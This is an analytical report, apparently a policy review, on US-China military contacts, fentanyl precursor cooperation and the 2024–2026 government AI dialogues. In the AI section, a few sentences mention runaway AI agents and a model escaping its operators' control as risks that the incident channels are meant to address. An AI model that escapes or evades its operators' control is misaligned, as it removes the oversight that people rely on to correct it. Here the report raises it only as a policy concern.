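The two accounts are compatible, but the American one is more detailed. It reports an agreement, though only on the importance of making progress, and mentions additional channels. The Chinese ministry described an "in-depth exchange of views" and then turned to the wider relationship, which is consistent with China's usual preference for settling political questions first. The presidents' "consensus" might include the memorandum.

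Neither side disclosed what the additional channels were. They could be lines to the theater commanders, a staffed desk in each capital, or something for a new subject such as space. The accounts also omit whether the officials exchanged a draft, whether they discussed the time allowed for answering a call, and what still divided them. The silence about the memorandum is a little discouraging, because the summit had ended only five weeks earlier with a promise to move quickly. But the 2014 memoranda took eight weeks, and the governments may not want to publicize an unfinished text.

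The maritime safety officers met in Shanghai on November 18–20 for their second working group of the year and their annual session. According to the Chinese defense ministry's account in Global Times, they discussed the situation at sea and in the air and ways to improve safety, and reviewed a year of the Rules of Behavior. They agreed only on the agenda for the 2027 working group.

This account is very close to the Chinese navy's description of the Honolulu session exactly a year before. The 2026 statement does not mention a review of typical encounters, as the 2025 one did, although the officers could hardly have reviewed the rules without discussing some cases. It also adds "practical" to the earlier description of the talks as "candid and constructive". The stated purpose changed more noticeably. In 2025 the Chinese navy stressed equality and respect, while in 2026 the ministry said the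 meetings were meant to carry out what the two presidents had agreed. Chinese officers now have explicit political backing to attend, but they could quickly lose it if relations between the presidents deteriorate.

The Chinese account omits how many unsafe encounters had taken place during the year, whether either side admitted a mistake, and what safety measures the officers considered. The MMCA permits this secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether a meeting was useful.

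The Shanghai session overlapped with the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen, which Trump and Xi had both committed to attend. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents also agreed during Trump's trip that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

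### The visit that had not happened

On November 6, 2026, Stephen Orlins, president of the American nonprofit National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, told a maritime forum in Sanya, Hainan, that Hegseth and Paparo might soon visit China. The South China Morning Post reported his remark the next day. Paparo's visit would be the first by the top American commander in the Pacific since 2015.

A week later a reporter asked the Chinese defense ministry about the visits. Its spokesperson, Chen Xi, replied that the two defense establishments "have maintained coordination on dialogues at different levels", as Xinhua also reported. Chen did not confirm or deny the visits, and gave no date. By early December neither government had announced a date, and there was no report that either man had made the trip. Hegseth had been in Beijing in May, but as part of Trump's delegation. A separate visit would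 give him time with Dong and perhaps with Xi, who received Mattis in 2018.

### How much of this is new?

The clearest advance is in the rank of the officials who meet. An American defense secretary has visited China again, and the Chinese commander responsible for Taiwan has met his American counterpart. A visit by Colby would raise the level of the policy talks too. But Dong's meeting with Hegseth in 2025 was no higher in rank than his meeting with Austin in 2024, and China has sent less senior officials to the region's defense conferences. When the Southeast Asian defense ministers and their partners met in the Philippines in October 2026, China sent the defense attaché from its embassy there, according to Interaksyon's *China to send defense attaché to ASEAN meeting in Philippines* (2026). Dong had met Hegseth at the same annual meeting the year before. Beijing may prefer to deal with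 Washington directly, without American allies present.

US and Chinese maritime officers met twice a year from 2024 to 2026, so the second Trump administration has kept the schedule it inherited. Keeping it has some value, since the same meetings stopped for more than a year after August 2022.

The promised memorandum and the talk of additional channels are new, but both remain plans. If an American and a Chinese aircraft had collided in early December 2026, the two governments would probably have relied on the same telephone procedure as in 2015. Paparo's one advantage over his predecessors would have been that he had met the Chinese commander on the other side of the strait.

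### Who can speak for the PLA?

Xi's campaign against corruption in the armed forces has removed many of the officers Washington used to deal with. By May 2026, those investigated included two former vice chairmen of the Central Military Commission, Zhang Youxia and He Weidong; Miao Hua, who ran its political work; and General Liu Zhenli, whose video call with Brown in December 2023 had begun the restoration of military contact. Only one uniformed officer, General Zhang Shengmin, remained on the commission formed in late 2022. Two former defense ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, have received suspended death sentences, according to Beijing Bulletin.

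The Pentagon has apparently had trouble working out who has taken over. One of the South China Morning Post's sources said that higher-level talks would help it understand "who is now in charge of what". A chairman of the Joint Chiefs who wants to repeat Milley's 2020 call needs to know before a crisis which Chinese general to ask for and whether that general has any influence.

The purges probably also make Chinese officers more cautious. They already needed the party's approval before talking to foreigners in an emergency, and generals who have seen their superiors disappear have even less reason to act on their own. With so few officers left on the commission, more decisions may have to wait for Xi himself. In the first hours after a collision, he may be asleep or not yet informed, so a shorter chain of command might not produce faster answers.

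So far the purges have not stopped scheduled meetings. Ye Jiang led the Chinese side at the policy talks in both September 2024 and December 2025, which suggests some continuity in the office that manages foreign contacts, and Yang met Paparo in Canada. These meetings are a weak test of the purges' effect, however, because officers can clear their remarks in advance. The purges would matter most during an unplanned call, and there is no public record of one in this period.

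Beijing Bulletin suggests that the purges of Wei and Li may explain why Chinese defense ministers now avoid the Singapore forum. But Dong traveled to Malaysia in October 2025 and met Hegseth there, which counts against this explanation. The purges might still have made him more careful about public debates, where an unscripted answer could cause trouble at home.

### Taiwan and the price of a visit

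Disputes over Taiwan did not stop the talks in these two years, although each government gave the other reason to complain. The PLA held large exercises around the island in April and December 2025. The maritime officers still met that April, and their next meeting after the December exercise took place in May 2026. Hegseth announced new channels the day after he complained about Chinese naval activity. In December 2025, Washington approved about $11 billion in arms sales to Taiwan, more than the package that led Beijing to suspend contacts in 2010, but Trump's visit to Beijing still went ahead.

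Beijing seems to have applied its pressure to the senior visits instead. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that China would not approve Colby's trip until Trump had decided on another arms package for Taiwan, worth $14 billion. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman declined to say whether the two were linked and repeated that Beijing opposed all such sales. The maritime working group met in Honolulu a week later. If the report is right, Beijing withheld a prominent visit but kept the safety meetings going, as it had in 2011 and 2024. That is better for crews at sea than its approach in 2022, when it cancelled safety meetings too.

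It could also be a more effective way to bargain. Chinese experts had said that Beijing would treat Trump's decision on the sale as a key sign of whether he was serious about "strategic stability". An administration that wants its defense secretary to visit Beijing has a reason to postpone the sale, and Hegseth's silence in Singapore about Taiwan is consistent with that caution. But Trump had other reasons to avoid a quarrel that spring, including the aircraft and farm sales he had just announced, so a delay would not prove that he had held back the weapons in exchange for military talks.

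## What has cooperation on fentanyl achieved, and how was it tied to other talks?

The United States and China have bargained even more openly over fentanyl control than over military visits. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use as a painkiller and anesthetic. Synthetic opioids, mostly illegally made fentanyl, were involved in more than two-thirds of US overdose deaths in 2023.

### From Chinese chemicals to American buyers

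Chinese sellers once shipped finished fentanyl directly to the United States. China was the source of 97 percent of the high-purity fentanyl that American authorities seized from incoming shipments in 2016 and 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). Today Chinese companies mostly sell precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Criminal groups in Mexico use them to make the drug and smuggle it into the United States. India is also a major source of precursors.

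This trade is hard to police because the same industry supplies drug makers, farms and plastics factories. Liu (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* that a company that supplies traffickers can look like any other exporter, with a website, sales staff and a shipping account.

Brokers in Chinese money-laundering networks can match cartels that have drug money to clean with people in China who want foreign currency and chemical suppliers who want to be paid. In 2024, American financial firms reported about $1.4 billion in transactions that they suspected were linked to fentanyl. The chemicals themselves cost very little by comparison. The US Treasury alleged that CIBanco, a Mexican bank, passed $2.1 million from companies in Mexico to Chinese precursor suppliers over four years.

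The State Department has said it has no evidence that the Chinese government deliberately directs drug shipments to the United States. Washington complains instead that Beijing doesn't police Chinese companies hard enough. Beijing replies that American demand is the root of the problem, and that China is helping the United States with a domestic failure.

### The record from 2019 to 2024

On May 1, 2019, after a request from President Trump, China put all fentanyl-related substances under control as a class. Laboratories could make thousands of variants, so China defined the class by chemical structure, and chemists could no longer escape the law by slightly altering the molecule. Direct shipments from China almost stopped, and the State Department confirmed in 2025 that they had not come back. But production moved to Mexico, and American deaths from synthetic opioids kept rising to a peak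 of 77,695 in the year to June 2023.

China began to stall on drug cooperation in 2020 as relations worsened over human rights, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *China Announces Restrictions on Chemicals After Deal with Trump on Fentanyl Tariffs*. It formally broke off cooperation in August 2022 as one of its responses to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The following year, Washington added China to its list of major drug-producing countries.

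The White House (2023) announced that Biden and Xi had revived the talks in November 2023, with a focus on precursors. Within days, China's narcotics commission warned companies about selling chemicals that could end up in illegal drugs. A joint working group first met in Beijing on January 30, 2024. Both sides sent officials to its senior meeting that summer who could act on a tip about a particular company or parcel. According to the White House (2024), China sent police, customs and commerce officials, and the United States sent drug agents, customs officers, postal inspectors and Treasury officials.

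China says the two sides have exchanged information more than 100 times since 2024. Liu points out that the American accounts contain too little detail to check this. Two results are easier to verify:

- On September 1, 2024, China placed seven more chemicals under control, three of them fentanyl precursors.
- In November 2024, US prosecutors announced charges against a Chinese company, Hubei Aoks. They said Chinese police had told them of arrests in a parallel case and of the company's dissolution.

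In the same year, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) closed its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou, reportedly to save resources, but kept those in Beijing and Hong Kong.

### The tariff bargain

On February 1, 2025, Trump imposed a 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods, saying Beijing had failed to stop precursor suppliers and money launderers. He added another 10 percent in March. Beijing responded with its own tariffs and paused cooperation on fentanyl, according to Transport Topics' *China to Restrict Chemicals After Deal on Fentanyl Tariffs*. In May, Trump hinted that he could lift the tariff if China made progress, The Washington Times (2025) reported. In July, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said Washington had "disregarded China's goodwill", according to China Daily.

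Beijing nevertheless brought two more precursors under control that July. Tariff pressure may have helped, but a 1988 UN convention already required China to control every fentanyl precursor under international control, and these two were the last it had left to add.

The two presidents reached a deal in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. China promised to halt the flow of fentanyl precursors to the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The deal also covered rare earths, semiconductors and access to China's market. In return, the United States would halve the fentanyl tariff to 10 percent on November 10, according to Walczyk's *U.S. & China Trade Talks* (2025).

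On that same day, China announced export controls on 13 precursors. FBI director Kash Patel, who had just been to Beijing, told reporters that "the Chinese government agreed on a plan to stop fentanyl precursors", according to The Star's *US outlines agreement with China to curb fentanyl chemicals as tariffs ease* (2025). Chinese sellers now needed a license to ship the 13 chemicals to the United States, Mexico or Canada, but not elsewhere, so a trafficker could presumably order them through another country.

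Vanda Felbab-Brown, a drug-policy scholar at the Brookings Institution, thought Beijing had benefited from this. In her view, the Trump administration had ignored what China was already doing in 2024. After the tariffs, Beijing could propose resuming measures it had offered before and "get double points" for them.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law, including the fentanyl tariff on China. The ruling ended the American side of the bargain, but Beijing added to its controls rather than dropping them. In May, shortly after Trump's visit, it brought three more chemicals under the North American licensing rule, for a total of 16, and warned companies about eight others. It extended the export controls again around the September summit in Washington. Just before that summit, China's top court, prosecutors and police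 published standards for convicting and sentencing people in fentanyl cases.

China may have continued the drug measures because they had become part of a larger trade truce, which it still wanted. AP's *Takeaways from Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that in September the presidents extended the truce by only two months beyond its November expiry. Xinhua's *China firmly committed to global drug-control cooperation* (2026) gives the official Chinese explanation: tariffs had badly damaged cooperation, which recovered once the presidents met and Washington eased the tariffs.

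Police cooperation also continued. Patel met China's public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, in Beijing in July 2026. In August a Wuhan court sentenced a father and son to six years and five and a half years in prison, in a case that began with a DEA tip in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). That month Chinese police arrested 21 people after receiving US leads in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). The Wuhan case involved stimulants and the other involved ingredients for synthetic cannabinoids, so they are good evidence that the two police forces can work together but weaker evidence about fentanyl.

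In 2025 the State Department complained that Chinese enforcement remained "uneven and opaque" and that Beijing often failed to act against companies selling chemicals not yet on its lists. Traffickers can switch to a new chemical faster than officials can list it. Liu would therefore judge China by refused licenses, customs seizures, prosecutions and closed companies, though there is still little public information on any of these.

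### Did cooperation reduce deaths?

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, counts overdose deaths from all drugs. The table lists its totals alongside the state of cooperation in each year. Most of the totals come from Liu's testimony.

| Year | US overdose deaths | Drug cooperation with China |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 106,699 | Stalling |
| 2022 | 107,941 | Formally suspended from August |
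| 2023 | 105,007 | Suspended until November |
| 2024 | 79,384 | Working group active; new precursor controls in September |
| 2025 | About 70,000 (provisional) | Paused after the tariffs; revived by November |

Deaths involving synthetic opioids fell faster, from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024 and about 38,000 in 2025. Overdose deaths have continued to fall since, to an estimated 66,937 in the 12 months to April 2026, about 40 percent below the peak in the year to August 2023, according to *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026).

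The timing of the fall in deaths does not fit the diplomacy well. Deaths began to fall in mid-2023, when cooperation was suspended and China's new precursor controls were more than a year from taking effect. They kept falling in 2025 after Beijing paused cooperation again.

Seizures and purity also fell. American officers seized more than 50,000 pounds of fentanyl in 2024, the first year since at least 2019 in which the total did not rise, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*. DEA figures show that the average purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25 percent in the autumn of 2023 to 11 percent a year later. The agency also believed that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling controlled precursors abroad, and that many Mexican producers were struggling to get key ingredients. This assessment is the most direct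 evidence that Chinese controls had some effect, though it is the agency's own interpretation of a secret trade.

### The supply-shock debate

Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) made the main case for a sudden shortage in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They combined American and Canadian government data with discussions among drug users on Reddit, and concluded that a major disruption in the fentanyl trade, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", had sharply reduced deaths from mid- or late 2023.

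Vangelov and Reuter's *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?* reports that the word "drought" appeared in 18 of 13,682 discussions on a Reddit forum about fentanyl between January 2020 and June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 from then until October 2024. That is a rise from about one discussion in 760 to one in 28. Forum users aren't typical of everyone who takes fentanyl, but they had no obvious reason to invent a shortage.

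Deaths fell in Canada at around the same time. Its producers also buy precursors from China, but its drug policies differ a good deal from American ones, with more emphasis on public health. Jonathan Caulkins, one of the researchers, called the parallel "really striking" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), since a change in American treatment policy could hardly have saved lives in Canada.

The link to Beijing is the weakest part of the argument. Little information is available on what the Chinese government did in 2023, and Fortune (2026) described the paper as a bit speculative. The researchers suggested that China might have quietly begun enforcement before the November summit. Felbab-Brown doubted this because strained relations at the time made secret cooperation less likely (*Fentanyl Deaths Fall As Evidence Points To China Crackdown Trump Long Advocated*, 2026). Beijing might still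 have acted for its own reasons without telling Washington, but in that case American diplomacy would deserve little credit.

In September 2026, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues repeated part of the analysis region by region in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*. They reasoned that if purity drives deaths, deaths should rise when purity rises as well as fall when it falls. The DEA's purity figure doubled between July 2022 and September 2023, but over the same months the monthly death rate from fentanyl fell by 45 percent in the Midwest, 20 percent in the Northeast and 15 percent in the South. It rose only in the West, by 9 percent.

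The researchers then removed each series' underlying trend to see whether unexpected changes in purity came with unexpected changes in deaths in the same month. While purity was rising, they found only a modest link in the West and no meaningful link elsewhere. While purity was falling, the link was statistically significant in the Northeast and Midwest but not in the other two regions.

They also compared deaths with US inflation and consumer confidence, neither of which could directly cause overdoses. The *Science* paper had reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths, where 1 is a perfect match. Before any filtering, the correlation with deaths was 0.63 for inflation and −0.73 for consumer confidence. Many things rose and fell together after the pandemic, so a correlation between two of them is weak evidence that one caused the other.

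This seriously weakens the statistical argument, but it does not disprove a shortage. Each period in the new study covered only 12 or 15 months, and the researchers had to apply one national purity figure to every region. That figure is doubtful because in 2023 and 2024 the DEA concentrated its testing on seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what users buy on the street. Some of the rise and fall in purity may therefore reflect a change in what the laboratories tested. The evidence from Reddit posts does not depend on the purity data.

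The supply-shock theory makes it harder to explain when deaths peaked. By Dasgupta's count, 45 states reached their highest death rates before mid-2023, 25 of them in 2020 or 2021. In Toronto, deaths peaked in late 2020 or early 2021, but fentanyl purity stayed high until 2024. A shortage that began in 2023 could have accelerated these declines but did not start them.

### Other explanations for the fall

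Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, became much easier to obtain, and more people received treatment for addiction. Peter Reuter, another of the *Science* researchers, does not think naloxone can account for such a large drop, according to EMS1. He also sees little sign that demand fell, because prices did not. According to an essay published by Brookings, neither of the two policy measures it examined was likely to have had a substantial effect. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that many measures expanded at once and together could achieve more than a study of any single one would suggest.

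There may also be fewer people at risk. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* reports that the estimated number of Americans with an opioid addiction fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019, as doctors prescribed fewer opioids. Models published in 2021 and 2022 predicted a fall in deaths, and one put the peak in 2023. These forecasts deserve some weight because they were published before the decline and could not have been fitted to it. People still using fentanyl may also have learned to take less of it, or to smoke it instead of injecting it.

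Another supply explanation is disruption in Mexico rather than action by Beijing. Austin, Timbs and Potter (2026), in *Triangulating Friction Points in the Fentanyl Supply Chain*, compared shipping records, seizures and deaths to work out where the disruption began. They attribute a substantial part of the decline to operations that destabilized the Mexican cartels, in addition to any effect of precursor controls.

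If Chinese controls were still causing a general shortage of fentanyl in 2026, it had not reached the western states. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) reports that fentanyl levels in the urine of western patients in addiction treatment fell by 59 percent from early 2023 to the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268 percent over the next two years, to about 50 percent above their starting point. Levels fell in the rest of the country. In the same period, western dealers appear to have moved from counterfeit pills to powder, which is usually stronger.

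China's 2019 controls almost certainly ended the direct fentanyl trade, but American deaths kept rising. The precursor controls came too late to have started the later decline in deaths, though they may have made it steeper or longer. Liu similarly treats the supply shock as plausible but unsettled.

### Does linking issues help?

Drug cooperation gives both governments measurable results. Washington can point to 16 chemicals on a list, and Beijing could point to a tariff cut of ten percentage points. Maritime safety officers have no similar results to show, because their job is to prevent collisions. Measurable results make drug cooperation easier to defend at home, but they also make it easier to trade for concessions in other talks.

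People who favor linking fentanyl to other issues can cite the timing of China's actions. China controlled fentanyl as a class after a US president asked it to, and it announced new export controls around the summits of October 2025, May 2026 and September 2026. Liu criticizes tariffs as a blunt tool but accepts that they made fentanyl a top bargaining issue and may have sped up China's decisions. A president who wants a successful summit can get a chemical added to a control list in weeks, even when officials in a working group might spend years asking for it.

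The argument against linking drug cooperation to other issues is that a government can take back what it gave in a bargain. Beijing withdrew drug cooperation in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan, and again in 2025 over tariffs. The Chinese scholar Zha writes in *Synthetic opioids management in Sino–American relations* that drug control has risen from "low politics" between specialist agencies to "high politics" between governments. The Drug Policy Alliance (2026), an American campaign group, warns that new tensions could lead China to relax enforcement, which might bring stronger fentanyl and more deaths. Linking may also reward delay, since a government that expects something in return for its next measure has a reason to save it for a summit.

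Beijing does not always suspend linked channels together. In 2022, during a dispute over Taiwan, it stopped drug talks and military safety meetings on the same day. In 2025 it paused drug cooperation over US tariffs, but its maritime safety officers still met the Americans that April. A dispute over Taiwan seems to endanger every channel, while the tariff dispute mainly hurt drug cooperation, which Washington had tied to the tariffs. This is a reason to keep safety meetings out of trade bargains, even if a president could win concessions by including them.

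Liu would combine regular working-level contact with pressure, and hold China to results that outsiders can check. This would make it harder for Beijing to get something in return for the same promise twice. Either government could still quit, and the short trade truce gives them an early opportunity to do so.

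## What have the governments' AI talks covered since 2024?

At their summit in Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold their governments' first talks on AI. The White House readout said the purpose was to address the risks of advanced AI systems and make them safer, while the Chinese readout only listed government talks on AI among the summit's results. Under the Chinese wording, an official could raise almost any topic, including American limits on selling China the advanced chips used to train and run AI models.

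### Geneva, May 2024

The delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the senior technology official on Biden's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. American officials told reporters beforehand that they did not expect joint results and would not negotiate over technology controls.

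Each government then published its own account. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected sternly to American restrictions on their AI industry, and said the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Both called the discussion constructive. Neither account included a joint project or a date for another meeting.

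The two governments could not easily trade concessions on these two complaints. Washington defended its chip controls partly by arguing that China's armed forces would misuse AI, so a Chinese admission of misuse would have helped justify the controls. Easing the controls would have weakened a policy that Washington's complaint about misuse supported.

A second round seemed possible in August 2024, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing and the Chinese account of his talks included another AI meeting "at an appropriate time". The meeting did not take place before Biden left office in January 2025. Neither government fully explained why, but the American election was little more than two months away when Sullivan visited, and after it Beijing had little reason to bargain with an outgoing administration. In December and January, Washington also tightened the chip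 rules that the Chinese delegation had complained about.

The two governments reached some agreement on AI even without a second round of talks. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the UN General Assembly, and in November the two presidents issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. That statement was the governments' most specific AI result of the Biden years, and officials reached it outside the AI talks.

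### The new talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks around their Beijing summit in May 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had announced few details by July. Worry about AI had grown in both countries after April, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at carrying out cyberattacks.

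The first exchange took place in New York on Sunday, September 20, three days before Xi's state visit began. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations, met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devotes one sentence to AI, after a longer passage on trade. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent described the system of notices about AI incidents as an American proposal. He also expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in November and seek a common view of major risks such as runaway AI agents, which act on their own and escape their operators' control (Sing Tao Daily, *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制*, 2026).

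Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called the New York exchange the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Geneva meeting had come earlier, but under different ministries and with much less senior participants. A vice premier and a treasury secretary can settle things that a department head would have to refer upward, but they had little time to do so in New York. Chinese participants said the schedule had been very tight and that the two sides would take up specific questions in November, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account.

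### One agreement, two vocabularies

The AI Dialogue came out of the Washington summit. The White House published its terms late on Friday, September 25, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Chinese state media followed within hours. The table compares the American terms, as given in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), with those in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

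| Point | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | "Artificial intelligence", or AI |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on AI |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |
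| Shared terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention |

The two versions match closely except for the name. Both governments made AI's benefits a subject of the talks as well as its risks, which is broader than the purpose the White House gave at Woodside. Beijing had pressed for that balance, and it also suits Trump, who does not want the talks to treat AI mainly as a threat.

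The Trump administration's use of "superintelligence" to mean AI in general could cause trouble, because researchers usually reserve the term for a system far more capable than any person. CBS News reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on the term, but Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" in November. The difference is harmless for most purposes, but it could affect whether an official reports an accident with an ordinary model, since the agreement might cover all AI or only its most powerful forms.

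### Preparing for Shenzhen

Trump and Xi were due to meet again on November 19 in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. On November 10, Bessent described Washington's goals for the AI Dialogue in Shenzhen to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said they had already agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

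At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for more cooperation on trade, technology and culture and for careful handling of differences, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). All the detailed plans for AI in that account come from Bessent.

Yuyuan Tantian had published a different agenda after the September summit. It began with definitions, because the governments cannot coordinate if they disagree about what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The second subject was incident reports, and the third was a wider framework in which China would participate fully and more countries would be heard. The account drew on conversations with people involved in the Chinese negotiations, but it is not an official negotiating document.

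The two agendas overlap on incidents. Bessent's interest in testing could also fit with a discussion of definitions, since a laboratory that tests for dangerous behavior has to decide what to look for. A wider framework is much harder for Washington to accept because Trump opposes global regulation of AI.

Sharing test methods also carries risks. A general method, such as giving a model a simulated network and seeing whether it can break in, reveals little. But the results would show how capable a country's best systems are, and the other side might learn from a detailed test how to produce the ability it measures. The governments could start by sharing general methods and keeping the results to themselves, though each would then learn less about the other's models.

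### Did the November round take place?

The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. Their meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026). Xinhua's account includes remarks by Trump on the relationship and Taiwan, but none on AI. Bessent afterward listed an understanding about human involvement in military decisions among the trip's main achievements.

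BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a less reliable report from a news aggregator, described an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. It also reported Trump's remark that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition. Xinhua did not mention guardrails, and neither government published any, so the phrase probably describes a general understanding.

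It is less clear whether officials also held the promised round of the AI Dialogue. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and he was there with Trump. He and Chinese officials may have discussed AI privately there and counted that as the round. But no report of a separate session had appeared by early December, and there was no public participant list, agenda or date for another meeting. On November 24, after the summit, the Chinese business publication Caixin still described the next round in a caption as scheduled for November.

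The lack of an announcement is significant because Beijing did announce a comparable meeting. On November 19 the commerce ministry said that the new Board of Trade had held its first session by video six days earlier, and that a working group on agriculture would soon meet. The ministry could easily have announced a formal AI round at the same time if one had taken place that week. The governments may have met quietly, as they sometimes do on sensitive subjects, but the available evidence suggests that they either missed their own date or made the round part of the summit.

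Missing the date by a few weeks would not matter much. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, which could give officials another deadline. A longer delay would begin to resemble 2024, when both governments remained willing in principle but officials did not meet.

### Public doubts and private talks

Trump had spent September arguing against the fears that the talks were supposed to address, calling them a hoax on Truth Social, his social network. On September 22 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI and reject any global mechanism to control it. Two days later, hours before he saw Xi, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was also China's position, and that his guardrail was the Department of Justice (Stan (2026), in *‘Always under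 human control’*).

In public, Xi sounded as if he wanted to do more about AI, saying at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep its development under human control. According to the Chinese readout of his private talk with Trump, which lasted about 90 minutes, Trump said that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. Beijing had an interest in quoting him this way, and the White House had not published its own readout by the next morning. Still, Trump approved the AI Dialogue a day later, so he was evidently more willing to support cooperation on AI in private than in his posts.

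One way to reconcile this is that Trump objects to limits on American companies but sees little harm in a conversation or a warning line. At the September summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he again opposed global rules in Shenzhen. An arrangement in which the two governments only tell each other about accidents would not conflict with either position.

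The Chinese position is also mixed. Chinese state media have called warnings of an AI catastrophe fearmongering, while Yuyuan Tantian wrote that both governments would need to know at once if a model escaped its operators' control. Beijing has reason to dismiss catastrophic warnings because they often come from American companies, and strict safety rules could favor those companies or justify keeping chips from China. But talking about human control lets Beijing look like the more responsible power. Roytburg noted that Xi's phrase closely resembled what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before.

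China has also been building a separate group of partners. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to the developing world as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". China had made a similar complaint in Geneva.

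### Chips in the same week

Washington gave Beijing another reason for that complaint just before Shenzhen. On November 16, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The new steps covered data centers outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing chips. China had already objected to recent American economic restrictions when He spoke with Bessent and Greer by video on November 6, according to Xinhua, whose account of the call did not mention AI.

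The presidents still met three days after the new restrictions. Bessent said that Trump took a very firm line on chips. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could license remained the H200, a second-tier product of the American company Nvidia, and Bessent said that they had ordered few of these while China tried to develop its own. The small number of orders may have made the quarrel easier to contain, since Beijing would have had more reason to disrupt the summit over a chip that its companies were desperate to buy.

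Bessent said the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", though he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using (Lawder and Chiacu). The Chinese readout from September suggests that Beijing sees a closer connection between the understanding and competition. In it, Xi says the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", and chip controls are the most obvious example of guarding.

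### Why the Treasury leads

The officials leading the AI talks on both sides also negotiate tariffs. CCTV News reported that He Lifeng and Bessent held the New York exchange as their countries' designated leads, under the trade consultation mechanism. This is a large change from Geneva, where a national security official and diplomats led the talks.

The arrangement has practical advantages. Bessent and He meet often, can speak for their presidents, and already know each other's limits. They can discuss AI alongside a trade round even when neither government would announce a special trip for it. The main AI developers in both countries are private companies, so officials who deal with business every day are a reasonable choice for discussing how companies test their models.

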